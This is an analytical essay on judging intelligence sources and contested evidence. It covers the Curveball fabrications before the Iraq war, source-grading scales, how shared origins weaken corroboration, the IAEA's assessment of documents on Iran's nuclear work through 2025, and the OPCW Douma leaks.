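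Five senior officials of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, later told Drogin and Goetz, who were reporting for the Los Angeles Times, that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. The officials said they had warned the Americans of this. Their account is hard to reconcile with the story of the accident, and by then the BND had good reason to shift the blame. But if the officials were right, somebody between Germany and Washington turned Curveball's inferences into eyewitness testimony.

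The BND questioned him and passed its accounts to the Defense HUMINT Service, which collected intelligence from human sources for the Pentagon. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent almost 100 reports from Curveball to other American agencies. The BND would not let the Americans question him. It said he refused to speak to them and knew no English.

One American, a Defense Department official on loan to the CIA, did meet Curveball in May 2000. The official wanted to find out whether he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, as a survivor of the accident might have been. The result was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English. The CIA did not get to question him properly until March 2004, a year after the invasion.

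Nobody in the American government checked who Curveball was. Defense HUMINT considered itself a mere "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether to believe him. The analysts had only the reports, so they could judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but not whether he had ever worked where he said. They found nothing obviously wrong with the story and treated that as a reason to trust him.

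### Warnings that did not reach Powell

Early in 2001 the BND reported that Curveball was "out of control" and that it could not find him. That same year two foreign services pointed out that images of a site he had described showed a wall across the path he said the trailers used. The CIA's weapons analysts set this aside, speculating that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool American intelligence. In April 2002 another service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it was inclined to believe much of what he said because of the technical detail he gave.

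A BND representative gave the bluntest warning over lunch that autumn, telling the head of a CIA division that Curveball had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be inventing his story. He added that the BND would deny this if anyone asked. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the case against Iraq had plenty of other support.

On 19 December 2002 one of his subordinates argued at a CIA meeting that nobody should rely on Curveball. She said Curveball's reporting had improved suspiciously over time, and he had become less helpful once he had the right to stay in Germany. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, technically accurate and corroborated. The subordinate answered that the corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described. But the official who had called the meeting deferred to the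 analyst, who knew the case best.

In late January the CIA's station in Germany cabled that the BND had not been able to verify Curveball's reports. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and mentioned the problem to the director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before Secretary of State Colin Powell addressed the UN Security Council. McLaughlin remembers no such warning, and Tenet denies that they discussed Curveball. Powell had spent days trying to remove doubtful material from his speech, but the speech he gave on 5 February 2003 still included the claim about mobile laboratories.

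The Silberman-Robb Commission could not establish who had told whom, but it found that the criticism became milder whenever somebody wrote it down or passed it to a superior. Defense HUMINT had sent Curveball's reports to the other agencies, while the CIA shared the messages about his behaviour only with its own analysts.

### How one source came to look like four

In October 2002 the agencies gave the government a joint estimate that attributed its claim about mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". Of the four sources, Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the other three had supplied one each.

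The second source, another asylum seeker, said in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities. He retracted the claim in October 2003, but Defense HUMINT did not withdraw his report. The third source came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The fourth described equipment on trucks and railway cars.

The man from the exile group should have been given no weight. The CIA and a foreign service judged him a fabricator soon after his first interview in February 2002, and Defense HUMINT issued a notice saying so in May. But it neither recalled his report nor attached the notice to it. Analysts had to remember the notice and recognise a report's source, which was not always clear from the text. By July they were using his report again, and it went into the October estimate and then into Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew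 about the notice attended both meetings that checked the speech but did not realise that one passage came from this man.

Some of the other support for Curveball's account depended on the account itself. A CIA memorandum of December 2002 listed, among the reasons to believe him, that American contractors had confirmed or replicated his design, and added "(it works)". Leitenberg investigated this claim in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* and, according to FAS, concluded that nobody had built a replica and that apparently only drawings existed. Even a working replica would have shown only that such a laboratory was possible.

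After the invasion, soldiers found two suspicious trailers. Curveball looked at photographs of them and identified parts like those he had described, and in May 2003 the CIA presented the trailers as probable proof of the programme. The trailers were supposed to corroborate his account, but the case for what they were relied partly on his own word. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

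Analysts also treated the failure to find the laboratories as support for Curveball's claim. The CIA wrote in a memorandum to a senior official that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". The inference had some basis, because Iraq had hidden weapons before, as Hussein Kamel's defection had confirmed. But a search cannot test a claim if finding a laboratory and finding nothing both count as support for it.

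### How the story came apart

In the summer of 2003 American analysts went to Iraq and questioned the people Curveball had named. They all denied knowing of any such project, and its supposed designers had never heard of him. His former supervisors said he had lost his job in 1995, the year he claimed the project began. Travel records the CIA obtained in January 2004 showed that he was abroad during the 1998 accident. When CIA officers finally questioned him that March, he could not explain how trailers had driven through a six-foot-high wall. In May the CIA formally declared his reporting false and withdrew it. CIA analysts who had pressed the agency to admit he had duped it were forced out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

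Al-Janabi admitted to Chulov and Pidd (2011), in *Defector admits to WMD lies that triggered Iraq war*, that he had invented the trucks and factories to bring down Saddam. "I had the chance to fabricate something to topple the regime," he said, as quoted in Fox News' *Iraqi defector admits lying about WMD to topple Saddam Hussein*. He may also have wanted permanent asylum, since the CIA had guessed as much and he became less helpful after he got residence.

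Curveball's confession needs checking because he is a known liar, and he hedged it by saying, "Maybe I was right, maybe I was not right." The travel records are much better evidence that he lied. According to DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel report*, he also said that the BND had confronted him with a denial from his former boss, that he had then gone back on his story, and that the BND kept taking him seriously. We have only his word for this, but if true, it was the most serious missed warning.

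### Grading the source and the claim

The letters and numbers that intelligence services use to grade sources and information come from the Admiralty system, which dates from the 1940s and was adopted by NATO. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) lists the wording used by the US Army, which called credibility "accuracy".

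| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports proved true, and the number on how well this report fits everything else that is known. F and 6 mean that the officer has no basis for a judgement, and they are not the worst grades on their scales. An unknown source therefore starts at F, however good the story is.

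In October 2002 the agencies treated Curveball's central claim, that Iraq was producing biological agents in trucks, roughly as a B1. That grade is a reconstruction, based on their calling him "credible" and citing other sources as confirmation. Most readers would have taken "credible" as a judgement of the man, which belongs under the letter, but it apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, which belongs under the number.

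When Curveball first appeared, F3 would have been a fair grade, since he had no record, his story was plausible and nobody had confirmed it. By the autumn of 2002 the number should have been 4, because the wall contradicted an important part of his account. The letter would still have been F. In the US Army manual's wording, reproduced in Wikipedia's *Intelligence source and information reliability*, a D source has provided valid information in the past and an E source has a history of invalid information, and no one had yet established either about Curveball. But his own handlers now suspected him of making things up, so an F4 would have needed a note saying so. Only the evidence of 2003 and 2004 justified E5.

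A single grade could not have covered all 100 of Curveball's reports anyway. Some of the buildings he described stood where he said they did, and his reports of their locations deserved a 1 or a 2, but his claims about what went on inside them should have been graded separately.

### Do users keep the two scales apart?

Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968), whose results Samet summarises, examined the ratings officers gave to reports during a US Army field exercise. Matching pairs (A1, B2, C3 and so on) made up 87% of the ratings, and B2 alone accounted for 74%. If the officers had judged source and information separately, they would probably have given more mixed grades, such as B4 or D2.

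This is partly to be expected, because reliable sources tend to send true reports. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969) point out in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems* that Army exercises at the time rarely included ambiguous or deliberately deceptive messages, so the officers may have had few chances to award an A5 or an E1. Still, three-quarters of all ratings fell in one box out of thirty-six, which looks like habit. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who have studied the system more recently, suggest that B2 is the safest grade to defend because it makes the report sound useful without making the officer sound overconfident.

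In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their instructors' answer about 15% of the time on reliability and 49% of the time on accuracy. A flow chart that led them through the decision did not help. Ringel and colleagues concluded that the whole procedure took too long for officers in the field.

Samet tested how people read the grades by giving written tasks to 37 army captains who had nearly finished an intelligence course. He repeated most of the tasks two weeks later. (He left out another 12 captains because their answers were incoherent.) In one task, the captains imagined two reports, each predicting an attack on a different camp, and chose the likelier attack from the grades alone. In each of the 100 pairs, one report had the better letter and the other had the better number, for example A3 against C1. The captains chose the report with the better number 72%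 of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

In another task the captains saw either the letter or the number of a grade and estimated how likely each possible value of the other was. Ten treated the scales as independent, so they did not use a B to predict the number. The other 27 expected the letter and number to match. Army doctrine also treated the scales as independent, but the 27 had a point. If all you know about a report is that a usually reliable person sent it, you should expect it to be true. The mistake comes when an officer raises the number because the source has a good reputation, and a reader then counts the letter and the number as two separate reasons for belief.

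The captains also turned grades into probabilities, on average giving an A1 report a 96% chance of being true, an E1 report 75% and an A5 report 38%. One step on the number scale changed their estimates about as much as two steps on the letter scale. They disagreed widely about the words, though, taking "fairly reliable" to mean anything from 40% to 80%. Samet recommended replacing both scales with one probability that takes everything into account, including the source.

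Recent experiments have complicated his findings. In *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023) had intelligence analysts judge the same grades twice, and the analysts were less consistent when letter and number clashed. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public, using a different measure of error, and did not find the same effect. The analysts were least consistent when letter and number agreed. Mandel, who worked on both studies, and his co-authors now think the earlier result may have come from how they scored it.

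Kelly and colleagues also found that the wording of the question affected analysts' ratings. When asked how accurate information was likely to be, analysts rated E1 above A5, but gave neither scale more weight for less extreme pairs. When asked how *trustworthy* the information was, they consistently preferred the grade with the better source. An official who is asked whether a leak is "trustworthy" may therefore base the answer on the leaker's reliability.

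None of these experiments tested whether graded reports lead to better decisions than ungraded ones. The case for keeping two grades is that they make the officer answer two questions, but they do that only if the officer also writes down a reason for each answer.

### Why reports with a common origin count once

A grade of 1 depends on confirmation by other sources, but that confirmation adds no evidence if they all got the story from the same place. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a secret programme exists, or odds of 1 to 4, and then a witness reports it. The investigator believes such a witness would come forward 40% of the time if the programme existed and 10% of the time if it did not, a likelihood ratio of 4. The report therefore raises the probability to 50%.

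Then a second report arrives. If it is independent and just as good, it multiplies the odds by 4 again and the probability becomes 80%. If its author copied the first report, it would have appeared whether or not the programme existed, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

The investigator usually won't know whether the second report is independent or a copy. Suppose there is an even chance that it is a copy, and that a copyist would produce it 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is true.

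chance of the second report if the programme exists: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

chance of the second report if it does not: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

The ratio is only 1.3, and the probability rises from 50% to about 57%. Even a one-in-ten chance of copying reduces the ratio from 4 to 2.5. Copying produces a second report so easily that a small suspicion of it makes that report much weaker evidence. Tracing where a second source got his information is therefore often more useful than finding a third source.

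Sources can share an origin without copying each other's words. *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006), which summarises Leitenberg's research, suggests that the idea of mobile laboratories may go back to Scott Ritter, a UN inspector. In 1998 Ritter told Ahmed Chalabi, the leader of an exile group called the Iraqi National Congress, that he suspected Iraq might have them. If the Congress's source then offered the Americans the same idea, he may have been repeating Ritter's guess as if it were inside knowledge. This is speculative, and it explains that source better than Curveball, since the CIA found no link between Curveball and the Congress.

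### Single-source rules and the lone witness

Many newspapers want a second source before they print a serious accusation from someone they will not name, though an editor can make an exception. Intelligence analysts may use a single source, but they should tell the reader when they do. Since 2007, a US directive has also required American analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. The difference makes sense because an editor has to decide whether to publish, while an analyst can report a claim and say how shaky it is.

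American analysts handled Curveball properly at first. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they could not confirm it. Less than a year later, with little new evidence, they dropped the caveat and wrote that Iraq "continues to produce" them.

A two-source rule would not have stopped Curveball, because three other sources appeared to support his account. Two officials who had read the same Curveball report could also have confirmed the story to a reporter in good faith. The rule is useful only if sources whose information has the same origin count as one.

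Applied strictly, though, a two-witness rule would exclude truthful witnesses to the best-kept secrets. Suppose five people know of a forbidden project and each independently has a 2% chance of talking. The chance that at least one talks is about 10%, but the chance that two or more do is only 0.4%. An investigator who insists on two witnesses would therefore throw out about 96% of the true cases in which somebody talked. Real insiders don't decide independently, since one person's example may encourage or frighten the rest, but the problem remains. In 1989 Pasechnik's accurate account of the Leningrad institute was the only one from an insider.

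An investigator with only one witness can still demand independent evidence, because physical evidence can corroborate the account. In Pasechnik's case it came from the equipment in the buildings he had pointed out. Curveball gave locations too, and by 2001 analysts had images that contradicted what he said about one of them. Where nothing can be checked, a single account is a good reason to start an inquiry, but it is not enough to find a breach. It is also a good reason to press for access to the witness, even if that strains diplomatic relations, as the Silberman-Robb Commission thought the CIA should have done with the BND. Some guilty states will escape under this standard, especially those that let very few people know what they are doing.

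## Documents of disputed origin in the Iranian nuclear file

In 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material peacefully, learned of a large set of papers about secret military work in Iran. Unlike the American officials who had Curveball's story but could not question him, the agency could question the government that supplied the papers. But it could not be sure who had written them, and Iran said they were forgeries.

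### What the papers contained

The fullest public description of the documents is in an annex to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), a report to the 35 governments on the agency's Board of Governors. The "alleged studies documentation", as the agency called it, included videos and more than a thousand pages of letters, technical reports, slides and engineering drawings, mostly about work said to date from 2002 and 2003.

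Some of the papers described the "green salt" project, a plan to make a uranium compound outside Iran's declared nuclear industry. Others dealt with explosives, including detonators that can fire almost simultaneously. The rest concerned Project 111, in which six groups of engineers supposedly went through at least 14 designs while working out how to fit a new round payload into the nose of the Shahab 3 missile.

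The agency said only that a member state had supplied the papers. According to an extract in Prairie Pundit's *Iran's "Green Salt Project"* (2006), the New York Times reported in early 2006 that an agency report on the green salt project relied at least partly on American intelligence.

Whether the papers could prove a violation depended on which rule Iran was accused of breaking. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, and Iran's safeguards agreement with the agency requires it to declare its nuclear material. Drawings of a missile nose are not nuclear material, so even if every page about Project 111 was genuine, Iran would not necessarily have broken the safeguards agreement by making them. Lawyers could argue over whether design work alone breaks the treaty.

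### Iran's case for forgery

The IAEA (2008) told its Board that it had shown Iranian officials papers on all three subjects in Tehran in April and May 2008. Iran answered with a 117-page assessment, in which it accepted that some of the names of people, places and organisations were correct. ElBaradei (2008) reported in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* that Iran still called all the documents fabricated or forged. The two claims are compatible, because a competent forger would use real names.

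Iran also argued that the agency had electronic files, which are easy to manipulate. An Iranian commentary, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, adds that anyone could collect some Farsi texts and make official-looking seals, signatures and letterheads.

A more specific objection was that letters about some of Iran's most sensitive military secrets had no security markings. *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (Common Dreams, 2009) reports that an unnamed official conceded this could damage the papers' credibility but said, "It's not a killer argument." He suggested that the suppliers might claim to have removed the markings themselves. That is possible, since a marking can reveal whose copy leaked, but a verifier should ask the supplier whether it did so and then request an unaltered page.

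Forgery was plausible. In 2003 the agency had exposed forged letters about Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger. According to another article on the same site (Common Dreams, 2009), a Russian scientist working for the CIA slipped flawed designs for a weapon component under the door of Iran's mission in Vienna in February 2000. The episode shows that an intelligence service was able and willing to produce misleading nuclear documents, but it is not evidence that anyone forged the alleged-studies papers, because the CIA meant the designs for Iran, not for inspectors.

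### How the agency tested the papers

The agency first assessed the documents themselves, and in 2008 it found them detailed and generally consistent. By 2011 its experts had studied the Project 111 reports at length and found them consistent with one another and with other information about the project. The material also included routine letters of the kind staff exchange in a real programme. Given the amount and complexity of the material, the agency thought it "not likely to have been the result of forgery or fabrication".

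A thousand pages of interrelated engineering documents would take a lot of work to forge, and each page would give the forger another chance to make a mistake. But an intelligence service would have the resources to do it, and the people most likely to notice a mistake were Iranians.

The agency also asked the supplying government what forensic checks it had run and where it had obtained the papers. Neither the government nor the agency has published the answers.

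More than ten states provided other information, including records of purchases, payments and foreign travel. Purchase records are especially useful because the seller, usually outside the accused country, keeps its own. For example, the IAEA had identified an Iranian enquiry about a high-speed camera, which can record an explosives test. According to the agency's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), Iran confirmed the enquiry but said the camera was for conventional work and that it had never bought it.

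Interviews gave the agency evidence that did not depend on any document. Its staff spoke to people who had done relevant work in Iran, and to a leading figure in the smuggling network that had helped Iran with centrifuges. They also met a foreign explosives expert who, according to one state, had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. The agency confirmed in three separate ways, including his own account, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. Iran has since admitted that he was there, but says he was helping to make tiny industrial diamonds. The interviews are good evidence that he was in Iran, but much weaker evidence of what he taught there.

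The agency added its own findings from satellite images, scientific publications and inspections. It also noted that the explosive system one state had described was the right size for the payload in the Project 111 drawings. In a footnote, however, the agency traced the design of that system to a document in the material it had shown Iran in 2008. If the design and the missile drawings came from the same set of papers, the match is further evidence that the papers are consistent with each other, but not independent support for them.

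Agency experts then considered what the payload could be, working with specialists from states that had not supplied the papers. They compared nuclear, chemical, biological and other options with the drawings and concluded that only a nuclear payload fitted. Iran agreed in May 2008 that the information, *if true*, would describe a nuclear weapons programme, so the main dispute was now whether the documents were authentic.

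In 2011 the agency judged the information behind its annex to be "overall, credible", which allowed for some papers to be inauthentic or wrong. But like the grade that analysts in effect gave Curveball, this judgment covered many claims of very different quality. Readers could not tell whether the agency was as sure of the test preparations, for which it had little evidence beyond papers, as it was of the expert's stay in Iran.

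### What Iran could not examine

Iran never received all the originals. The agency had much of the material only in electronic form, and the suppliers had not authorised it to give Iran copies. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's Director General until 2009, urged the suppliers to let him share more.

Iran had a good argument for seeing the originals. Only Iran could compare a disputed letter with real letterheads, staff lists and filing numbers. Paper originals also preserve details of ink, indentation and handwriting that scans lose. Full disclosure could have helped the agency too. The agency observed that Iran's 117-page response was mostly about form and format. This might suggest that Iran could find nothing wrong with the substance, but it is good evidence of that only if Iran had a fair chance to make its case.

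The suppliers may also have had good reasons to refuse. A copy could reveal who leaked it, and some weapons designs should not circulate at all. The accused can also learn from a disclosure what to clean up. In February 2012 the agency asked to visit a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Satellite images then showed that workers had demolished five other structures, altered the main building and scraped the ground over a wide area.

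A reasonable compromise would be to let neutral experts examine the originals and to show the accused enough to answer each specific claim. If the supplier refuses both, the verifier can still use the papers to decide where to look, but it should not declare a breach on the strength of them alone. (Whether a court may admit stolen papers is a separate question.)

Another objection, made in International Policy Digest's *IAEA Credibility and its Latest Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, is that the agency relied overwhelmingly on a handful of states that shared both intelligence and political aims. The agency answered that its sources were varied and independent, and that they agreed on technical content, names and dates. But friendly intelligence services exchange reports, so ten states may have far fewer than ten sources, and the agency has not published how each state got its information.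 The objection has little force against the interviews and the satellite images the agency bought itself, but much more against the papers about a nuclear test.

### What changed in 2015

Iran agreed to answer the agency's remaining questions as part of the diplomacy that produced the 2015 nuclear deal. It confirmed much of what the agency had believed about Iranian organisations, but denied that they had formed a weapons programme.

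The agency also visited two of the three workshops where, according to the Project 111 papers, technicians had made parts of the new missile nose. Both matched the papers' descriptions in their features and capabilities. This was real evidence for the documents, because a clumsy forger might have invented the workshops, though a well-informed one would have chosen real ones. The agency could not tell from the visits what anyone had made there in 2002.

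Several states had reported a large steel chamber at Parchin for explosives tests. The agency found nothing relevant on its first visits, in 2005, because the areas it selected did not include the right building. When inspectors entered that building in September 2015, the chamber was not there. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but samples showed no trace of them. The samples did contain two particles of what appeared to be processed natural uranium, which the agency considered too few to show any use of nuclear material. New satellite images supported earlier signs that a large cylinder had been at the site in 2000. The evidence undermined Iran's explanation but did not prove what had happened in the building.

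The agency also concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete and fragmented. It had noticed that some passages and values in the information it received from states were similar to those in articles by Iranian scientists. Authors often reuse their own phrases, so the similarity is some evidence that the information is authentic, but a forger could also have copied the articles. The evidence would be stronger if the articles had appeared after the agency received the information.

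Other findings favoured Iran. The agency judged the process in the green salt papers "technically flawed and of low quality" compared with what Iran already had in its declared industry. This counts against the papers being genuine, since a government with a good process has little reason to design a worse one, though a secret military team cut off from civilian specialists might have done so. The agency also found no sign that Iran had used the weapon design information from the smuggling network. It had received no new information since 2011 on preparations for a nuclear test or on the system for setting off the warhead.

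In December 2015, the IAEA assessed that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had taken place after that. It also assessed that none of the work had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain technical skills. The agency's Board of Governors closed its consideration of the matter that month.

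### The archive from Tehran

Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran in January 2018 and took what Israel says were the records of Iran's old nuclear weapons programme. On 30 April, Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, said the material consisted of 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on 183 compact discs. He opposed the 2015 nuclear deal, and President Trump withdrew the United States from it eight days after the presentation.

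Israel showed some of the documents to American reporters in July 2018 and to researchers from Harvard University's Belfer Center in January 2019. Israeli officials chose what both groups saw. The New York Times reported that it could not independently confirm that the papers were authentic. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, also obtained some of the documents and published analyses of them.

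The archive was better evidence than the alleged-studies files in one respect, because Israel had paper originals that a laboratory could examine, though no neutral laboratory appears to have published an examination of them. If the archive is genuine, every match between it and the earlier files makes those files more credible, provided the two sets did not come from the same people.

Israel chose what to release from the archive, so the released documents could also lack context even if every page is genuine. Israel could legitimately hold back weapons designs, but an inspector needs at least an index of the whole collection and the right to ask for neighbouring documents.

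### From documents to uranium particles

The archive had its greatest effect by helping to identify places where inspectors could look for uranium. In September 2018 Netanyahu publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in 2019, and at Varamin and a place known as "Marivan" in 2020. The IAEA (2025) told its Board that inspectors had found particles of human-processed uranium at all three sites. It judged that a new visit to a fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, would be pointless because Iran had cleared and levelled the site.

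Even a useful lead may need correcting. In 2011 the agency placed a large explosives test in the region of Marivan, a town in western Iran. By 2015 it had concluded that "Marivan" was the name of the test site itself. The site is in Abadeh county, in the south.

Iran disputes how the IAEA obtained and used its leads. The *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) attributes the leads to Israel and calls the documents about Varamin fabricated. It objects to photographs supposedly showing neutron detectors at Marivan, and to the use of one poor satellite image to argue that containers went from Varamin to Turquzabad. It also says the agency did not give Iran detailed information with its questions, though the agency says it did.

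The particles are much harder to dismiss, because the agency took the samples itself. Iran suggests that saboteurs contaminated Varamin and Turquzabad. Suppose inspectors would find particles at 60% of cleaned-up uranium sites and at 2% of sites that had never handled uranium, which gives a likelihood ratio of 30. If there were also a 5% chance, whatever the site's history, that somebody had planted particles that inspectors would find, the ratio would fall to about 9.

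chance of finding particles if the site handled uranium: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.62

chance of finding them if it did not: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069

The ratio falls to about 9. These invented numbers illustrate why possible sabotage deserves an investigation and why merely mentioning it does not cancel the finding. The agency also cannot give the finding at each site full weight, because the same saboteurs could have visited more than one site.

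The agency also had evidence that could help test the sabotage claim. According to Iran's reply, the agency said that particles from Turquzabad had the same signature as particles from Jabr Ibn Hayan, an Iranian government laboratory. If so, saboteurs would have needed material that matched the laboratory's. Iran answered that it had never received information about the match. The agency should share those results, since they come from its own measurements and are unlikely to expose an informant.

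Iran said that the buildings at Marivan had served a mine. The agency accepted a "possible explanation" for the particles and stopped treating the matter as outstanding, according to World Israel News' *IAEA closes two probes into Iran nuclear program*. The agency's next major report showed that it had closed the question without believing Iran's whole account of the site.

### The report and resolution of 2025

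In a comprehensive report sent to its members on 31 May 2025, the agency concluded that three locations had been "part of an undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s and that some activities had used undeclared nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) identifies the three as Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin. The agency also concluded that Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from the programme at a fourth site, Turquzabad, from 2009 to 2018.

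The agency listed Lavisan-Shian without any new samples, unlike the three places where inspectors found particles in 2019 and 2020. Iran complained that the agency's claims about a uranium metal disc and neutron sources at Lavisan-Shian were new and came without supporting documents.

The agency connected that site with uranium missing from the accounts of the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory. In 2011 inspectors measured 19.8 kilograms less at the laboratory than the 270.7 kilograms Iran had declared. The agency later decided the possible discrepancy was within the uncertainty of the measurements. By 2025, however, it considered some of the uranium from the laboratory's metal experiments unaccounted for. Iran denies any imbalance and says the material was under agency seal.

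Iran also argued that the Board had closed these issues in 2015. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* responds that the 2015 decision closed an investigation of weapons work, while the agency was now accounting for nuclear material. The second argument is stronger, because the agency has to keep looking for undeclared uranium even if someone once intended it for a weapon.

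On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution, published as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which found that Iran's failures since 2019 to give "full and timely cooperation" over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Board separately found that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted to a nuclear weapon. It did not find that Iran had diverted material or was building a weapon.

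The main conclusions rested on very different evidence:

| Conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Engineers studied a new payload for the Shahab 3 | Alleged-studies papers; visits confirmed the workshops but not the work |
| Iran may have prepared for a nuclear test | Papers and information from states |
| Iran modelled a nuclear explosive on computers | Information from states; similarities with Iranian publications |
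| Iran's account of the Parchin building was doubtful | Samples and satellite images |
| Processed uranium was present at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan | The agency's own samples |
| Iran had undeclared uranium at Lavisan-Shian | Apparently documents and other information, combined with the laboratory's accounts; no new site samples |
| The sites belonged to one structured programme | Documents and other information read together with samples and accounts |
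| Iran failed to comply with its safeguards agreement | Its conduct since 2019, including inadequate explanations for the particles |

The Board could therefore make its breach finding without deciding whether each disputed page was authentic. Even if every alleged-studies document were forged, Iran would still have owed the agency an explanation for the uranium. The conclusion about a structured programme depends more on the documents being authentic, because particles can show that uranium was present but not who was in charge or what they intended.

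### After the resolution

Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, and the United States later joined in. In September, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the agency's Board that the attacks had led to a complete suspension of inspections (IAEA, 2025). He and Iran's foreign minister had just agreed in Cairo on how to resume them. Iran later let inspectors into almost all of the undamaged facilities at least once, but told the agency in a letter of 2 February 2026 that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", as Newsday reported.

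The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then the agency has stopped almost all its safeguards work there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Without inspections, the agency has little chance of tracing what left Turquzabad in 2018 and would have difficulty checking another cache of documents on the ground.

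## The Douma leaks and dissent among chemical weapons inspectors

In 2019, papers leaked from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that states obey the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hardly anyone doubts that they came from inside the organisation, whereas outsiders could not be sure who wrote the alleged-studies papers, which Iran denied writing. In this case the insiders were accusing the verifier, as two of its inspectors disputed its conclusion that somebody had attacked the Syrian city of Douma with chlorine.

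### The finding of March 2019

On the evening of 7 April 2018, as Syrian government forces closed in on Douma, reports spread that gas had killed dozens of people in an apartment building. A yellow gas cylinder lay on the building's roof terrace with its nozzle over a hole in the concrete. A second cylinder lay on a bed in another building, in a room with a hole in the ceiling. The Syrian government denied any attack and said the rebels who held the city had staged one.

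A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria in response. The OPCW's inspectors did not reach Douma until 21 April, after residents had buried the dead. The three governments had therefore reached a conclusion and acted on it before the inspectors could start investigating.

The OPCW's *Report of the Fact-Finding Mission Regarding the Incident of Alleged Use* (2019) found "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas. It did not name a culprit, which was outside the team's mandate.

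The inspectors were more cautious about the individual pieces of evidence. Laboratories found no nerve agent, but they found two compounds in the wood that do not occur there naturally, bornyl chloride and trichlorophenol. Chlorine gas can lead to both, but other gases can also produce bornyl chloride, and household bleach can produce trichlorophenol. The inspectors favoured chlorine gas partly because they saw no signs of bleach. They called it "possible" that the gas came from the cylinders. Without autopsies, they could not link the victims' symptoms to a specific chemical. Outside experts in engineering, ballistics and metallurgy judged the damage on the roof terrace consistent with a falling cylinder, and modelled how the other cylinder could have come through the ceiling and ended up on the bed.

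### What each leaked document disputed

In May 2019 the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, made up of academics critical of Western accounts of the war, published an "Engineering Assessment" of the two cylinders on its website. It was dated 27 February 2019, two days before the official report. The "Engineering Assessment" concluded that both cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Only the Syrian government and its allies were flying over Douma, so this suggested that the rebels had staged the scene.

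The OPCW's head, Fernando Arias, told member states that the assessment pointed to who was responsible, which the fact-finding team had no mandate to decide. That was a weak reason for leaving the assessment out, because the official report also discussed the cylinders' trajectories.

According to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents*, WikiLeaks posted one email in November 2019 and five more documents in December, and four of the six concerned the earlier interim report of July 2018. In the first email, from June 2018, an inspector complained that a shortened draft misrepresented the team's findings. The draft reported "high levels" of chlorinated compounds where the laboratories had mostly found traces. It also stated that the gas had probably come from the cylinders, and it left out passages on whether the symptoms fitted chlorine and on how the cylinders were lying.

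Some of these objections do not apply to the final report. In March 2019 the OPCW wrote of "levels" without calling them high, and it had replaced "probably" with "possible" for the cylinders. People who quoted the email as proof against the final report were often criticizing wording that the OPCW had already removed. The dispute over how the cylinders got there, however, continued.

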